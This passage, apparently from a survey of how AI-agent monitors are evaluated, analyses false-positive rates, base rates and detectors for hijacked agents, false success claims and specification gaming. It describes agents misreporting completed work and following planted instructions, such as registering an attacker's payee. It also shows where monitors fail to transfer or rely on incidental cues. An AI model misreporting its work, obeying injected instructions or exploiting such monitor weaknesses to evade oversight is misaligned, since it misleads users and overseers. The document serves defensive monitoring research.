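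Adding or discarding alerts at random doesn't always show which prompt is better. Gemini catches 93 per cent of misbehaviour with the evidence prompt and 85 per cent with the verdict-only prompt, but its false-positive rate is also higher, at 58 per cent instead of 36. Discarding the evidence prompt's alerts at random until the false-positive rate falls to 36 per cent would cut recall to 58 per cent. Adding random alerts to the verdict-only prompt's until the rate reaches 58 per cent would raise recall only to 90 per cent. Each prompt is therefore better at its own false-positive rate, and choosing between them requires a limit on false positives or a weight for each kind of error. Yang and colleagues conclude that prompts mainly shift the operating point. This fits Gemini's results, but Qwen3-14B made fewer errors of both kinds when it had to quote evidence.

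Comparing miss rates alone can also make useful training look harmful. Yang and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3-8B, to recognise insecure code and then tested it on specification gaming in code. Its miss rate rose from 43 to 90 per cent, which they read as a failure to generalise, but its false-positive rate fell from 47 to 1 per cent. Randomly discarding the untrained model's alerts until its false-positive rate also fell to 1 per cent would leave it catching about 1 per cent of cases, compared with 10 per cent for the trained model. For an operator who can tolerate only a 1 per cent false-positive rate, training improved the monitor, though it is still a poor one. This result rests on very few false alarms, and the untrained model might have done better with a graded score.

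The overall figures also depend on the mix of categories. With the verdict-only prompt, DeepSeek-V3 missed 1 per cent of safety violations with a false-positive rate of 47 per cent, and 33 per cent of sycophantic answers with a false-positive rate of 21 per cent. A test set with more sycophancy would have given it a higher overall miss rate and a lower overall false-positive rate.

All the false-positive rates in the table are far above any budget discussed above. The lowest, 29 per cent, would produce about 29,000 false alerts a day at the company with 100,000 daily sessions. Routine traffic might produce fewer, because many of the benchmark's negatives come from requests that invited misbehaviour. Some models outside the table, including GPT-oss-120b and Grok-4-Fast, had very low false-positive rates. But a monitor that gives only a verdict has one operating point per prompt, so the benchmark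 cannot show how much misbehaviour Gemini would detect at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

### Language-model judges and word counts

An agent may tell a customer that it has issued a refund when the database contains no such refund. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this false success and compares two ways of detecting it. One is a language-model judge that reads the run and decides whether the agent completed the task. The other is a classifier trained on labelled runs to detect false success from weighted counts of words and word pairs.

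The main data come from tau2-bench, a customer-service simulation in which a program compares the final database with the correct one. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. Advani labelled 616 of the failures as false successes, using text patterns to find closing messages in which the agent claimed completion and did not admit failure. A manual check agreed with the patterns on 91.5 per cent of 200 labelled failures. The negatives are the 8,146 runs that succeeded.

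Advani tested five judges with five prompts on a sample of about 300 runs. The highest AUROC was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Giving judges the full task specification did not raise this maximum. On tasks absent from its training data, the word-count classifier reached 0.83 or 0.85, depending on the learning method. Advani thinks the judges scored lower because they treat confident language as evidence that the agent finished, and false successes contain a lot of it.

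Unlike the judges, the classifier was trained on labelled tau2-bench runs, which gave it an advantage. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.70, not far above the best judge's. With 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain, the simplest version's AUROC rose to 0.83. The result therefore favours the classifier mainly for operators who can label some of their own runs.

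Advani also reports that the classifier finds four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge when both flag the same share of runs. The last column below is calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Share flagged | Monitor | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Classifier | 51% | 72% | 1.5% |
| 5% | Judge | 6% | 56% | 4% |
| 10% | Classifier | 72% | 50% | 5% |
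| 10% | Judge | 13% | 58% | 8% |
| 20% | Classifier | 89% | 31% | 15% |
| 20% | Judge | 25% | 55% | 16% |

The ratio of four to eight is not a fair comparison of the classifier and the judge, because these figures come from test sets with different base rates. The base rate equals the share of runs flagged times precision, divided by recall, which gives about 7 per cent for the classifier's test set and 45 per cent for the judge's. If 45 per cent of runs are positives, even a perfect judge that flags 10 per cent of all runs can catch only 22 per cent of the positives.

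The false-positive rates allow a better comparison, and the classifier still performs much better. At a false-positive rate of about 15 per cent, it catches 89 per cent of false successes, while the judge catches about 25 per cent. The judge's higher precision in the lower rows comes from its test set. If 7 per cent of runs were false successes, a judge that flagged 10 per cent of all runs would catch about 16 per cent of the false successes, with a precision of about 11 per cent.

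The classifier's lead may be smaller on new tasks. Joining its three operating points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.91. That is closer to the 0.94 it scored on a random split, where the same tasks can appear in training and test data, than to the 0.83 it scored on unseen tasks.

Advani repeated the comparison on 1,879 runs from AppWorld, where coding agents operate simulated personal apps. The agent failed in every run, but it reported success in 1,425 of them and failure in the other 454. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. The judges' result is weak evidence of how good they are, because they had to say whether the agent completed the task, and the right answer was always no. A judge that answered perfectly and with full confidence would give every run the same score, for an AUROC of 0.5.

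### Auditing every action or only some

A language model can review each of an agent's actions before it runs, but this is expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a system in which a language model, the auditor, reviews only the actions that match a set of simple rules. Claude Sonnet 5.5 serves as the auditor and also tunes the rules and the audit prompt on development data. The auditor labels each action it reviews as benign, suspicious or malicious, and the system flags a run after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones.

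The test uses recorded runs from OpenAgentSafety, a set of simulated workplace tasks. Zhang and colleagues kept only runs on which two existing labels agreed, one from a program that checks the final state and one from a language model. This left 81 unsafe and 68 safe runs.

| System | Recall | False-positive rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
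| Untuned gate | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned gate | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The untuned gate has lower recall and more false alarms than the full audit, so its only advantage is its lower cost. The full audit and the tuned gate can't be ranked from these figures. Discarding half of the full audit's alerts would match the tuned gate's false-positive rate but cut recall to 41 per cent. Flagging extra runs at random would bring the tuned gate up to the full audit's false-positive rate but raise its recall to only 74.5 per cent.

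One way to decide is to weigh missed bad sessions against false alerts. At the company's base rate, the full audit would catch 1.7 more bad sessions a day than the tuned gate and raise about 5,900 more false alerts. Leaving aside the cost of tokens, the full audit is worth using only if a miss is at least about 3,400 times as bad as a false alert. Zhang and colleagues instead tune with a score that subtracts the false-positive rate and a small token penalty from recall. This score gives a percentage point of either rate equal weight, but for the company an extra point of recall means catching 0.2 more bad sessions a day, while an extra point of false positives means 1,000 more false alerts.

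Comparing the systems without prices would require several operating points for each. Zhang and colleagues could obtain these by varying the number of suspicious verdicts needed to flag a run, then compare recall at equal false-positive rates. They tried one such change, ignoring suspicious verdicts altogether. The tuned gate then had higher recall than the full audit (63.0 against 61.7 per cent) and a lower false-positive rate (4.4 against 7.4 per cent). The rule that three suspicious verdicts flag a run probably favoured the full audit's recall, because an auditor that reviews eight actions has more chances to reach three than one that reviews two.

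More runs would also make the comparison more certain. The false-positive rates are based on 8 and 4 false alarms in 68 safe runs, with 95 per cent intervals of roughly 6 to 22 per cent and 2 to 14 per cent. The full audit flagged ten unsafe runs that the tuned gate missed, and the gate flagged three that the audit missed. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9 per cent of the time. On the validation data, the tuned gate flagged 8 of 33 safe runs, or 24 per cent, even though many of those tasks also appeared in its training data.

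The auditor's provider also refused some requests, apparently because the runs contained harmful material, and Zhang and colleagues count these refusals as detections. If refusals were not counted, recall could be as low as 55.6 per cent for the tuned gate and 64.2 per cent for the full audit. Counting them is reasonable for an operator who blocks any run the provider refuses to process. But part of the measured recall then comes from the provider's filter, which could change without notice.

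### What random flagging would achieve

A monitor that stops a third of all runs at random will stop about a third of the bad ones. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) uses random stopping as a baseline for a monitor that withholds an agent's answer when the run looks unreliable. The monitor targets wrong answers, but the same comparison works for monitors that target misbehaviour.

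The monitor applies two rules. It withholds the answer after the agent's second failed or malformed tool call, and also when the answer contains a number that no tool returned. Gurram ran GPT-4o-mini on 600 tasks with and without it. The monitor withheld 33.5 per cent of the answers, and the share of tasks that ended in a wrong answer fell from 55.8 to 32.8 per cent. This looks like a large improvement. However, withholding the same share at random would have reduced wrong answers to

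55.8% × (1 − 0.335) = 37.1%

Only about 4 of the 23 points therefore come from choosing the right answers to withhold, and those come from the rule about failed calls. That rule stopped 139 runs, 85 per cent of them on tasks that the agent got wrong without the monitor. The rule about numbers stopped 62 runs, 24 per cent of them on such tasks. This is much worse than chance, partly because the rule flagged list numbering and parts of dates as invented values.

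Even the 4 points depend on the labels, which came from a crude comparison of each answer with a reference text. Gurram rescored the runs with a program that works out what the tools should have returned, which was possible for 475 tasks. The agent without the monitor was wrong on 331 of them. The monitor withheld 186 answers, 100 of them on tasks the agent had got wrong. Withholding the same number at random would be expected to include 130 such tasks. The monitor withheld answers on 30 per cent of the tasks the agent had got wrong and 60 per cent of those it had got right. Some of this gap is noise, because the labels come from separate runs of the same tasks and the agent does not always repeat its answers, but the results still provide no evidence that the monitor can recognise a wrong answer.

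The random-flagging baseline is easy to apply elsewhere because its true-positive and false-positive rates are always equal. Yang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-8B on sycophantic answers. It missed 15 per cent of specification gaming in code, compared with 43 per cent for the untrained model, but it also flagged 79 per cent of the proper solutions. Flagging 79 per cent of everything at random would miss 21 per cent, so most of the model's apparent improvement came from flagging more. A monitor can also clearly beat random flagging and still be useless at a low false-positive rate.

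### A single number for both rates

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. Its measure combines recall, or sensitivity, with specificity, the share of negatives that the monitor leaves alone. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), which adopts the measure, defines it as

g-mean² = TPR × (1 − FPR)

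The g-mean, the square root of g-mean², is the geometric mean of the two rates. Readers need to check which measure a study reports, because a g-mean² of 0.79 is a g-mean of 0.89.

The product is zero for a monitor that flags everything or nothing, and at most 0.25 for one that flags at random. It also doesn't change with the base rate, and yongzx, in *CoT monitorability*, argues for it over F1 for this reason. How often an agent misbehaves bears on whether to trust it, while the two rates show whether a monitor can tell when it misbehaves. This suits the measure's original purpose of comparing how readable different models' reasoning is, since an agent should not look harder to monitor merely because it seldom misbehaves.

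The measure is much less suitable for choosing a monitor that must stay within a false-positive budget. These are its values at some operating points, with the number of false alerts each would cause at the company.

| Recall | False-positive rate | g-mean² | False alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.01% | 0.800 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.1% | 0.799 | 100 |
| 80% | 1% | 0.792 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.810 | 10,000 |

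Cutting the false-positive rate from 1 to 0.01 per cent removes 99 per cent of the false alerts but raises g-mean² by only 0.008, less than the gain from one extra percentage point of recall. The operating point with 10,000 false alerts a day scores highest because g-mean² depends on the share of negatives that the monitor does not flag, which is close to one at every usable threshold. Selecting monitors by g-mean² would tend to favour those that do well at false-positive rates too high for practical use.

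The measure also varies for tests in which researchers change a model's input, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to determine whether the change influenced the answer. According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), the score for these tests combines sensitivity with the geometric mean of two specificities. If those were 99.9 and 90 per cent, the mean would be 94.8 per cent, hiding the fact that one false-positive rate was a hundred times the other. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) uses tests from the same collection, but reports only sensitivity for those in which the monitor judges whether the reasoning reveals the steps a task needs. A monitor that always answered yes would get a perfect score on that measure. Publishing sensitivity and each specificity beside any combined score avoids these problems with little extra work.

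### From a test set to ordinary traffic

Prepared test sets are good for comparing how well monitors detect misbehaviour. When two monitors are given the same cases, have had the same chance to learn from labelled examples and run at the same false-positive rate, a difference in recall larger than sampling error is due to the monitors themselves. That difference may not hold for other kinds of misbehaviour or other tools, and Abbasi and colleagues found that none of the eleven detector evaluations they audited fully tested whether it does.

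On the OpenAgentSafety test, 59 of the tuned gate's 63 alerts were correct, a precision of 94 per cent. At the company's base rate, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 0.25 per cent. Even that figure assumes that the company's legitimate sessions resemble 68 safe runs on which two labels agreed. Zhang and colleagues also left out runs in which the agent attempted something unsafe but did not complete it, although a monitor that blocks actions has to deal with such attempts.

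*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) tests monitors on partly artificial sessions. It takes harmful requests from existing datasets and has a language model write the rest of each session, including the results of tools that never run. In one control test, the monitors flagged a large share of sessions in which the agent was about to refuse the harmful request. If the monitors are meant to detect harmful actions rather than harmful requests, these alerts are false positives that may interrupt users or take up reviewers' time. The paper therefore warns against treating its AUROC figures, which don't account for when in a session an alert occurs, as evidence that the monitors are ready for real traffic.

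## Experiments with rare attacks and unfamiliar tools

A monitor that does well on a prepared test set may do badly when attacks are rare, when the agent uses tools missing from the monitor's training data, or when the sessions come from another source. Abbasi and colleagues tested one set of detectors under all three conditions. The detectors search records of finished sessions for hijacked agents, meaning agents that followed instructions planted by an attacker.

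### An audit of eleven evaluations

Abbasi and colleagues first audited eleven evaluations of similar detectors. In the test sets that contained both normal and anomalous samples, attacks or other anomalies made up 16.5 to 86.3 per cent of the total, and no evaluation varied that share. Only four evaluations reported a measure that covers all thresholds. Six included no test on a second benchmark or source, and the other five included only a partial one. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed some relevant work.

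*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) has the highest share of attacked sessions, with 3,797 attacked and 605 benign in its main dataset. A monitor that flagged every session in this dataset would have a precision of 86 per cent. If 2 per cent of sessions were attacks, the same monitor would have a precision of 2 per cent.

Only one of the eleven papers, *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025), reports recall at a fixed false-positive rate. It describes Meta's safeguards for agents and compares two versions of a filter for malicious prompts. The old version had a slightly higher AUROC on English text, 0.987 against 0.98, but at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent it caught 21.2 per cent of attacks, while the new one caught 97.5 per cent.

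### The benchmarks and the detectors

Most of the experiments use the benchmark from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026). It contains 12,536 agent sessions in five domains, including email, banking and coding, all written by a single language model. In 5,536 sessions the agent follows a planted instruction, and in 1,500 it notices such an instruction and refuses. Another 4,000 are ordinary sessions, and the remaining 1,500 are hard negatives, legitimate sessions that resemble attacks.

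In one of the attacks, an agent handling a loan application looks up the fees. The result includes a fake policy that requires verification through an outside address, and the agent registers that address as a payee. In one hard negative, an email contains a request to forward a document to an audit address, but the address belongs to the user's own company. Telling the two apart requires checking each action against the user's task and contacts. The model that wrote the sessions could not do this reliably when Pinjari and Saint-Germain used it as a reviewer. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, typically because they contained suspicious content. In a manual check of 1,200 sessions, 99.6 per cent were correctly labelled.

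The second benchmark, AgentDojo, has four simulated environments in which live agents carry out tasks. Each scenario, according to NIST, the US standards institute, gives the agent a legitimate task and exposes it to data containing an attack. The agent counts as hijacked if it completes the attacker's task. Abbasi and colleagues used recorded runs by five models, including 2,294 hijacked runs and 392 without an attack. They separately scored another 4,987 runs in which the attack failed.

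The experiments used five trained detectors, four of which are described here. The behavioural classifier uses ten features that do not name any tool, such as the length of the session and the number of distinct tools. The combined classifier also counts how often the agent calls each tool. Both are logistic regressions, which multiply each feature by a learned weight and add the results. The sequence network is a small neural network that reads the tool names in order and also uses the ten behavioural features. The text classifier uses weighted counts of words and word pairs from the whole session, including the planted instructions.

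The fifth, the step-embedding detector, uses a pretrained text model to turn each step into a list of numbers. It follows the design of *DriftNet* (2026), a detector by the researchers who made AgentDrift. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt it because those researchers had not released the code. Abbasi and colleagues also ran AlignmentCheck, the LlamaFirewall prompt for judging each of an agent's actions, with Llama 3.3 70B and with Claude Sonnet 5.5. They did not train either model for the task.

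The threshold for each trained detector was the score that 80 per cent of the training attacks reached, and it was not adjusted on test data. AlignmentCheck used the decision rule it was released with.

The AgentDrift test set has 831 attacks and 825 negatives. To estimate precision at an attack rate of 2 per cent, Abbasi and colleagues put the measured true-positive and false-positive rates into the precision formula. They also recalculated average precision for that rate. In an earlier version of the study, they instead discarded attacks until only about 17 remained, or 2 per cent of the set. The uncertainty interval for the combined classifier was then about two and a half times as wide as with reweighting, which uses all 831 attacks.

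### Precision at an attack rate of 2 per cent

The results on AgentDrift, with all tools familiar, are as follows.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural classifier | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 0.054 | 294 |
| Combined classifier | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 0.076 | 203 |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 0.238 | 58 |
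| Text classifier | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | at least 0.771 | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck, Llama | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 | 324 |

Most of the combined classifier's alerts would be false, despite its AUROC of 0.879. Among 1,000 sessions with 20 attacks, it would flag about 15 of the attacks and 188 legitimate sessions, or 12.2 false alerts for each true one. At the company with 100,000 sessions a day, it would raise about 19,000 false alerts daily.

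The sequence network has three times the precision, but it caught only 68.2 per cent of attacks, when its threshold was set to catch about 80 per cent. This is probably because the network gives higher scores to attacks it was trained on than to new ones, which makes a threshold based on training scores too strict. Setting the threshold on a separate calibration set would avoid this. The combined classifier would catch 1.8 more attacks per 1,000 sessions than the network, but it would also raise 144 more false alerts, or about 80 for each extra attack.

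The text classifier flagged none of the 825 negatives. This is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 0.4 per cent, which would mean about 400 false alerts a day at the company.

All these precision figures depend on the mix of negatives, 27 per cent of which are hard. At its threshold, the combined classifier flags 11.8 per cent of ordinary sessions and 38.7 per cent of hard negatives. At a 2 per cent attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all negatives were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard. Hard negatives probably make up less than 27 per cent of negatives in most companies' traffic, so the classifier's precision there would be nearer 0.117.

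The classifier also flags 21.8 per cent of sessions in which the agent resisted an attack. The precision figures exclude these sessions. Whether such alerts are errors depends on how the operator uses them. An analyst may want to know about attempted attacks, but a monitor that halts the agent would stop one that had behaved correctly.

### When the agent uses new tools

A detector trained on last year's sessions may be used on sessions with tools that did not exist then. Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test data that use a tool also found in the benign training sessions. They hid a random share of the tool names at test time to lower coverage without changing anything else.

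| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, none known | False-positive rate, all known | False-positive rate, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural classifier | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined classifier | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence network | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The ranking of the three detectors reverses gradually as the share of known tools falls, and is fully reversed when no tools are known. At 78 per cent coverage, the combined classifier's AUROC is 0.853, still ahead of the behavioural classifier's 0.830. At 48 per cent it is 0.825, level with the behavioural classifier's. The sequence network also falls behind the combined classifier between those two levels. An operator who chose a detector by its score on familiar tools could therefore have the wrong one once about half the tools were new.

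The false-positive rates rise because the detectors receive inputs that never occurred in training. The combined classifier's score is a sum:

score = tool part + behaviour part + constant

When a session contains only tools that were absent from the classifier's training data, every tool count is zero, and the tool part of the score is the same constant for every session. In tests where Abbasi and colleagues held out a whole domain with all its tools, this constant multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by between five and seven, so many more legitimate sessions crossed the threshold. A constant cannot change the order of the sessions, so the order gets worse for a different reason: it now depends only on the behavioural weights, which were fitted together with the tool counts.

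The sequence network represents every unknown tool with the same code. No training session contained an unknown tool, so the network never learned what the code should mean, and in the held-out domains it gave legitimate sessions much higher scores than in training.

This fault is easy to correct. Abbasi and colleagues trained another version of the network with a random fifth of the tool names replaced by the code for an unknown tool, a technique called dropout. Its AUROC was 0.943 with all tools known and 0.794 with none known, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5.3 and 7.0 per cent throughout. Dropout did not worsen the network's results on familiar tools, but with no known tools it still ranked sessions less well than the behavioural classifier.

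Dropout does not solve the whole problem, because a detector's threshold can fail even when the detector has no untrained inputs. The step-embedding detector can represent any tool name, and its AUROC stayed above 0.90 in every held-out domain. But its false-positive rate rose from 0.1 per cent to between 4.6 and 10.6 per cent in the medical, coding and web domains, and its recall fell to 34.5 per cent in banking. The scores had shifted together, up in some domains and down in others, so the old threshold no longer suited them.

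An operator can use unlabelled traffic from a new domain to remove some of the extra false positives. Abbasi and colleagues reset thresholds on 200 unlabelled sessions from the new domain so that each detector flagged the same share of sessions as before. The combined classifier's false-positive rate had been between 50 and 72 per cent in the individual domains, and the reset lowered its average to between 22 and 31 per cent. Resetting a threshold controls the number of alerts but doesn't improve how well a detector ranks sessions by suspicion. When they assumed an attack rate of 2 per cent, the sequence network caught only 12 to 27 per cent of attacks after the reset.

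New tasks lowered detectors' scores much less than new tools did. No detector's AUROC changed by more than chance could explain on tasks that were absent from training. Zavrak had found a large effect from new tasks. A detector that used tool names and a few other details scored 0.898 when training and test sessions shared tasks and 0.640 when they did not. The two results are compatible because all tasks in an AgentDrift domain draw on the same set of tools, so even new tasks involve familiar tools.

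The reversal may be less common in practice than on AgentDrift, whose domains share no tools. When Abbasi and colleagues held out one AgentDojo environment at a time, the combined classifier did not consistently do worse than the behavioural one. A company that occasionally adds a tool will also take a long time to reach 50 per cent coverage and can retrain before then.

### Moving to a second benchmark

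Abbasi and colleagues then trained the detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo. As a control, they trained the same kinds of detector on some AgentDojo user tasks and tested them on others.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural classifier | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined classifier | 0.473 | 0.797 |
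| Sequence network | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step-embedding detector | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Text classifier | 0.520 | 0.996 |

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance. At its training threshold, the combined classifier flagged 22.4 per cent of benign AgentDojo sessions and 22.5 per cent of hijacked ones.

A detector could do poorly on AgentDojo because its training did not transfer or because AgentDojo is too hard. The control helps separate these explanations by training the detectors on AgentDojo itself. The sequence network, the step-embedding detector and the text classifier all did well with this training, so AgentDojo is not simply too hard for them. The explanation is less clear for the behavioural classifier, because its features are fairly weak on AgentDojo even with the right training data.

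The experiment cannot show why transfer failed. Only 7 of the 67 AgentDojo tools occur in AgentDrift, but the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, how the attacks are built, what counts as a hijack and whether a real agent produced the sessions. The AUROC also depends on which sessions are used as negatives. When Abbasi and colleagues added the failed attacks as negatives, the combined classifier's AUROC rose from 0.473 to 0.626, because the classifier gave failed attacks lower scores than sessions without any attack.

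Classifiers that look for malicious prompts have a similar but smaller problem. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Abbasi et al., 2026) tests them on 17 datasets, holding out one at a time. It reports that the usual method of mixing all the datasets before splitting them overstated AUROC by 8 to 16.5 percentage points. Eleven of the datasets contain only malicious or only benign samples, so a classifier can often label a sample correctly by recognising which dataset it came from.

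### What the text classifier had learned

The text classifier is nearly perfect on either benchmark when trained on that benchmark, but useless when trained on AgentDrift and tested on AgentDojo. Its word weights suggest that it relies on incidental features of the training data. On AgentDrift, the strongest sign of a negative is the string "2026", which has nothing to do with whether an agent has been hijacked. The string occurs in 74 per cent of ordinary training sessions and 85 per cent of failed attacks, but in under 5 per cent of successful attacks and in none of the hard negatives.

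Pinjari and Saint-Germain gave the model that wrote the sessions separate instructions and one worked example for each category, and it tended to repeat itself within a category. One invented internet domain appears in 28.9 per cent of the planted instructions, and 75.3 per cent of the hard negatives mention $5,000. When Abbasi and colleagues removed such patterns by masking names or deleting all digits, the text classifier's AUROC changed by at most 0.001, so the differences it relies on must be spread over many words.

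Even the names of invented users can reveal whether a session is an attack. Pinjari and Saint-Germain ran several generation jobs in parallel, and in four of the five domains most jobs made up their own users and companies. A program looked up each test session's user and company in the training data and guessed the category most common there. It was right about whether the session was an attack 86.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.8 per cent for always guessing "not an attack". Abbasi and colleagues checked whether their detectors relied on these names by keeping users and companies in the test set out of the training set. They found no clear loss in any of 25 comparisons, and the wording of the sessions was a bigger problem for these detectors than the names.

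On AgentDojo, the text classifier mostly detects attempted attacks. Five fixed phrases from the attack text occur in 99.6 per cent of hijacked sessions and in no benign session, so a rule that searches for them has an AUROC of 0.998. But the phrases also occur in 94.7 per cent of sessions in which the attack failed. The rule therefore cannot distinguish a hijacked agent from one that ignored the attack, and it would be of little use against an attack with different wording.

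These findings cast doubt on other high scores on the same data. *DriftNet* reports an F1 of 0.983 on AgentDrift. The step-embedding detector modelled on it reached 0.973 in a similar but not identical test, then did no better than chance on AgentDojo. The original might do better there, but its AgentDrift score is weak evidence that it can recognise hijacked agents elsewhere.

### AlignmentCheck on both benchmarks

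Without training on either benchmark, AlignmentCheck ranked AgentDojo sessions well, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama and 0.934 using Claude. The usefulness of its alerts varied much more than its AUROC.

| Model and benchmark | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 0.096 |
| Claude, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 0.320 |
| Llama, AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 0.073 |
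| Claude, AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 0.054 |

On AgentDojo, the two models have almost the same AUROC and recall, but Claude's precision is more than three times Llama's. On AgentDrift, Claude has the lower precision, so an operator could not choose between them from one benchmark alone. Claude's precision of 0.320 is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.203 to 0.591, because it depends on about 15 false alarms among 392 benign sessions. Some of these were sessions Claude refused to judge, which the released rule treats as flags. Without refusals, the false-positive rate would be 2.8 per cent.

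Meta's own results looked better. On an in-house test with 300 malicious and 300 benign scenarios, Chennabasappa and colleagues report that AlignmentCheck with Llama 4 Maverick detected over 83 per cent of attacks at a false-positive rate of 2.5 per cent. At an attack rate of 2 per cent, this would give a precision of about 40 per cent. On AgentDojo, they report that it cut the share of successful attacks from 17.6 to 2.9 per cent, while the share of tasks completed fell from 47.7 to 43.1 per cent. They count a completed task as lost if AlignmentCheck flags it, so it must have flagged about one in ten of the benign runs that succeeded. With recall of about 84 per cent and an attack rate of 2 per cent, that implies a precision of only about 15 per cent, so a loss of under five percentage points in completed tasks can correspond to five or six false alerts for each true one.

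The false alarms are partly due to the rule that one "true" flags the whole session. Legitimate AgentDrift sessions average about 5.4 steps. If errors at different steps were independent, Llama's false-positive rate of 22.1 per cent per session would correspond to only about 4.5 per cent per step. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), which tests a guard that checks each call against a policy, notes the same effect in recordings that average 15 calls. At 4.5 per cent per step, a 15-call session would have an even chance of a false alarm.

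AlignmentCheck is better than the text classifier at distinguishing attempted from successful hijacks. It flagged 6.3 per cent of the failed attacks on AgentDojo with Claude and 21.2 per cent with Llama, while the text classifier trained on AgentDojo flagged 30.8 per cent. AlignmentCheck judges only whether the agent's actions fit the user's request, and does not read tool outputs. Abbasi and colleagues think this may be why it transfers, but acknowledge that their design cannot show this.

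AgentDojo may also suit this approach unusually well. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more, and that the tasks take 3.49 steps on average. It also notes that such benchmarks rarely contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a web shop's request to log in before paying. An agent that follows such instructions takes steps the user never mentioned, some of which AlignmentCheck might flag.

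### How far the results reach

AgentDrift is entirely synthetic and comes from one model. AgentDojo provides only 392 benign sessions for estimating false-positive rates, and GPT-4o produced 81 per cent of its hijacked runs. Neither benchmark contains a company's real traffic. The attack rate of 2 per cent is an assumption, and Abbasi and colleagues report average precision only for attack rates of 1 per cent or more, far above the running example's 0.02 per cent. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, they calculate a precision of 0.004 for the combined classifier.

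Abbasi and colleagues also observed these failures only in AlignmentCheck, simple detectors of their own and one reconstruction of a published design. Their AlignmentCheck results may be too favourable, because Meta had evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with that benchmark in mind, and because a model from the Llama family generated AgentDrift. The results may instead be too harsh, because they ran AlignmentCheck without the prompt filter that accompanies it in LlamaFirewall and with models other than Meta's default.

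They followed written analysis plans but registered none of them externally, and they wrote some of them after seeing related results. The AlignmentCheck plan was the only one whose predictions all came before the results, and they recorded a digital fingerprint of it before the monitor's first call. The AlignmentCheck results therefore deserve more confidence than the explanations for the reversed rankings, although the arithmetic on rare attacks does not depend on when they wrote a plan. One of the AlignmentCheck predictions was that precision at a 2 per cent attack rate would be clearly below 0.5 on both benchmarks. This held for Llama but not for Claude, whose interval on AgentDojo extends above 0.5.

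### What researchers should report

Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC together with precision at a fixed threshold and recalculated average precision, for stated attack rates such as 1 to 10 per cent. Researchers should state the mix of negatives used to calculate each precision figure and give the false-positive rate for each kind of negative.

Evaluators should also give recall for each kind of attack, because overall recall depends on the mix of attacks in the test set. A simple classifier that Pinjari and Saint-Germain trained on AgentDrift caught 88.0 per cent of full hijacks, in which the agent serves the attacker for the rest of the session, but only 8.2 per cent of partial hijacks, in which the agent soon returns to its task. Its overall recall was 55.4 per cent.

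Researchers should set thresholds using data outside the test set and report how those thresholds perform on each test set. They should report tool coverage for every split, and at least one split should contain many new tools. Abbasi and colleagues also recommend running a simple text classifier on every benchmark. If it scores nearly 1, as it did on both of their benchmarks, a high score from a more elaborate detector may mean very little. Claims about transfer need a control trained on the target benchmark. Released monitors such as AlignmentCheck need the same tests as trained ones, including a test of their own decision rule at a stated attack rate.

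These recommendations leave out recall at a fixed low false-positive rate. Abbasi and colleagues set every trained detector's threshold by its recall on training attacks, so the false-positive rates on AgentDrift range from 0 to 28 per cent. An operator who can accept a false-positive rate of at most 1 per cent cannot tell from these results what share of attacks the sequence network or the combined classifier would catch. Abbasi and colleagues have published their code and result files, including every AlignmentCheck score, so other researchers could calculate recall at that rate without running the language models again.

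## Experiments that set the threshold before the test

Abbasi and colleagues published their AlignmentCheck scores, so anyone can find the threshold at which the monitor flags 1 per cent of the test negatives and calculate its recall there. Operators can't choose a threshold this way, because they have to set it before the sessions it will apply to take place. Some researchers therefore set the threshold on separate data and then measure both error rates on a fresh test set.

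### Nominal and realised false-positive rates

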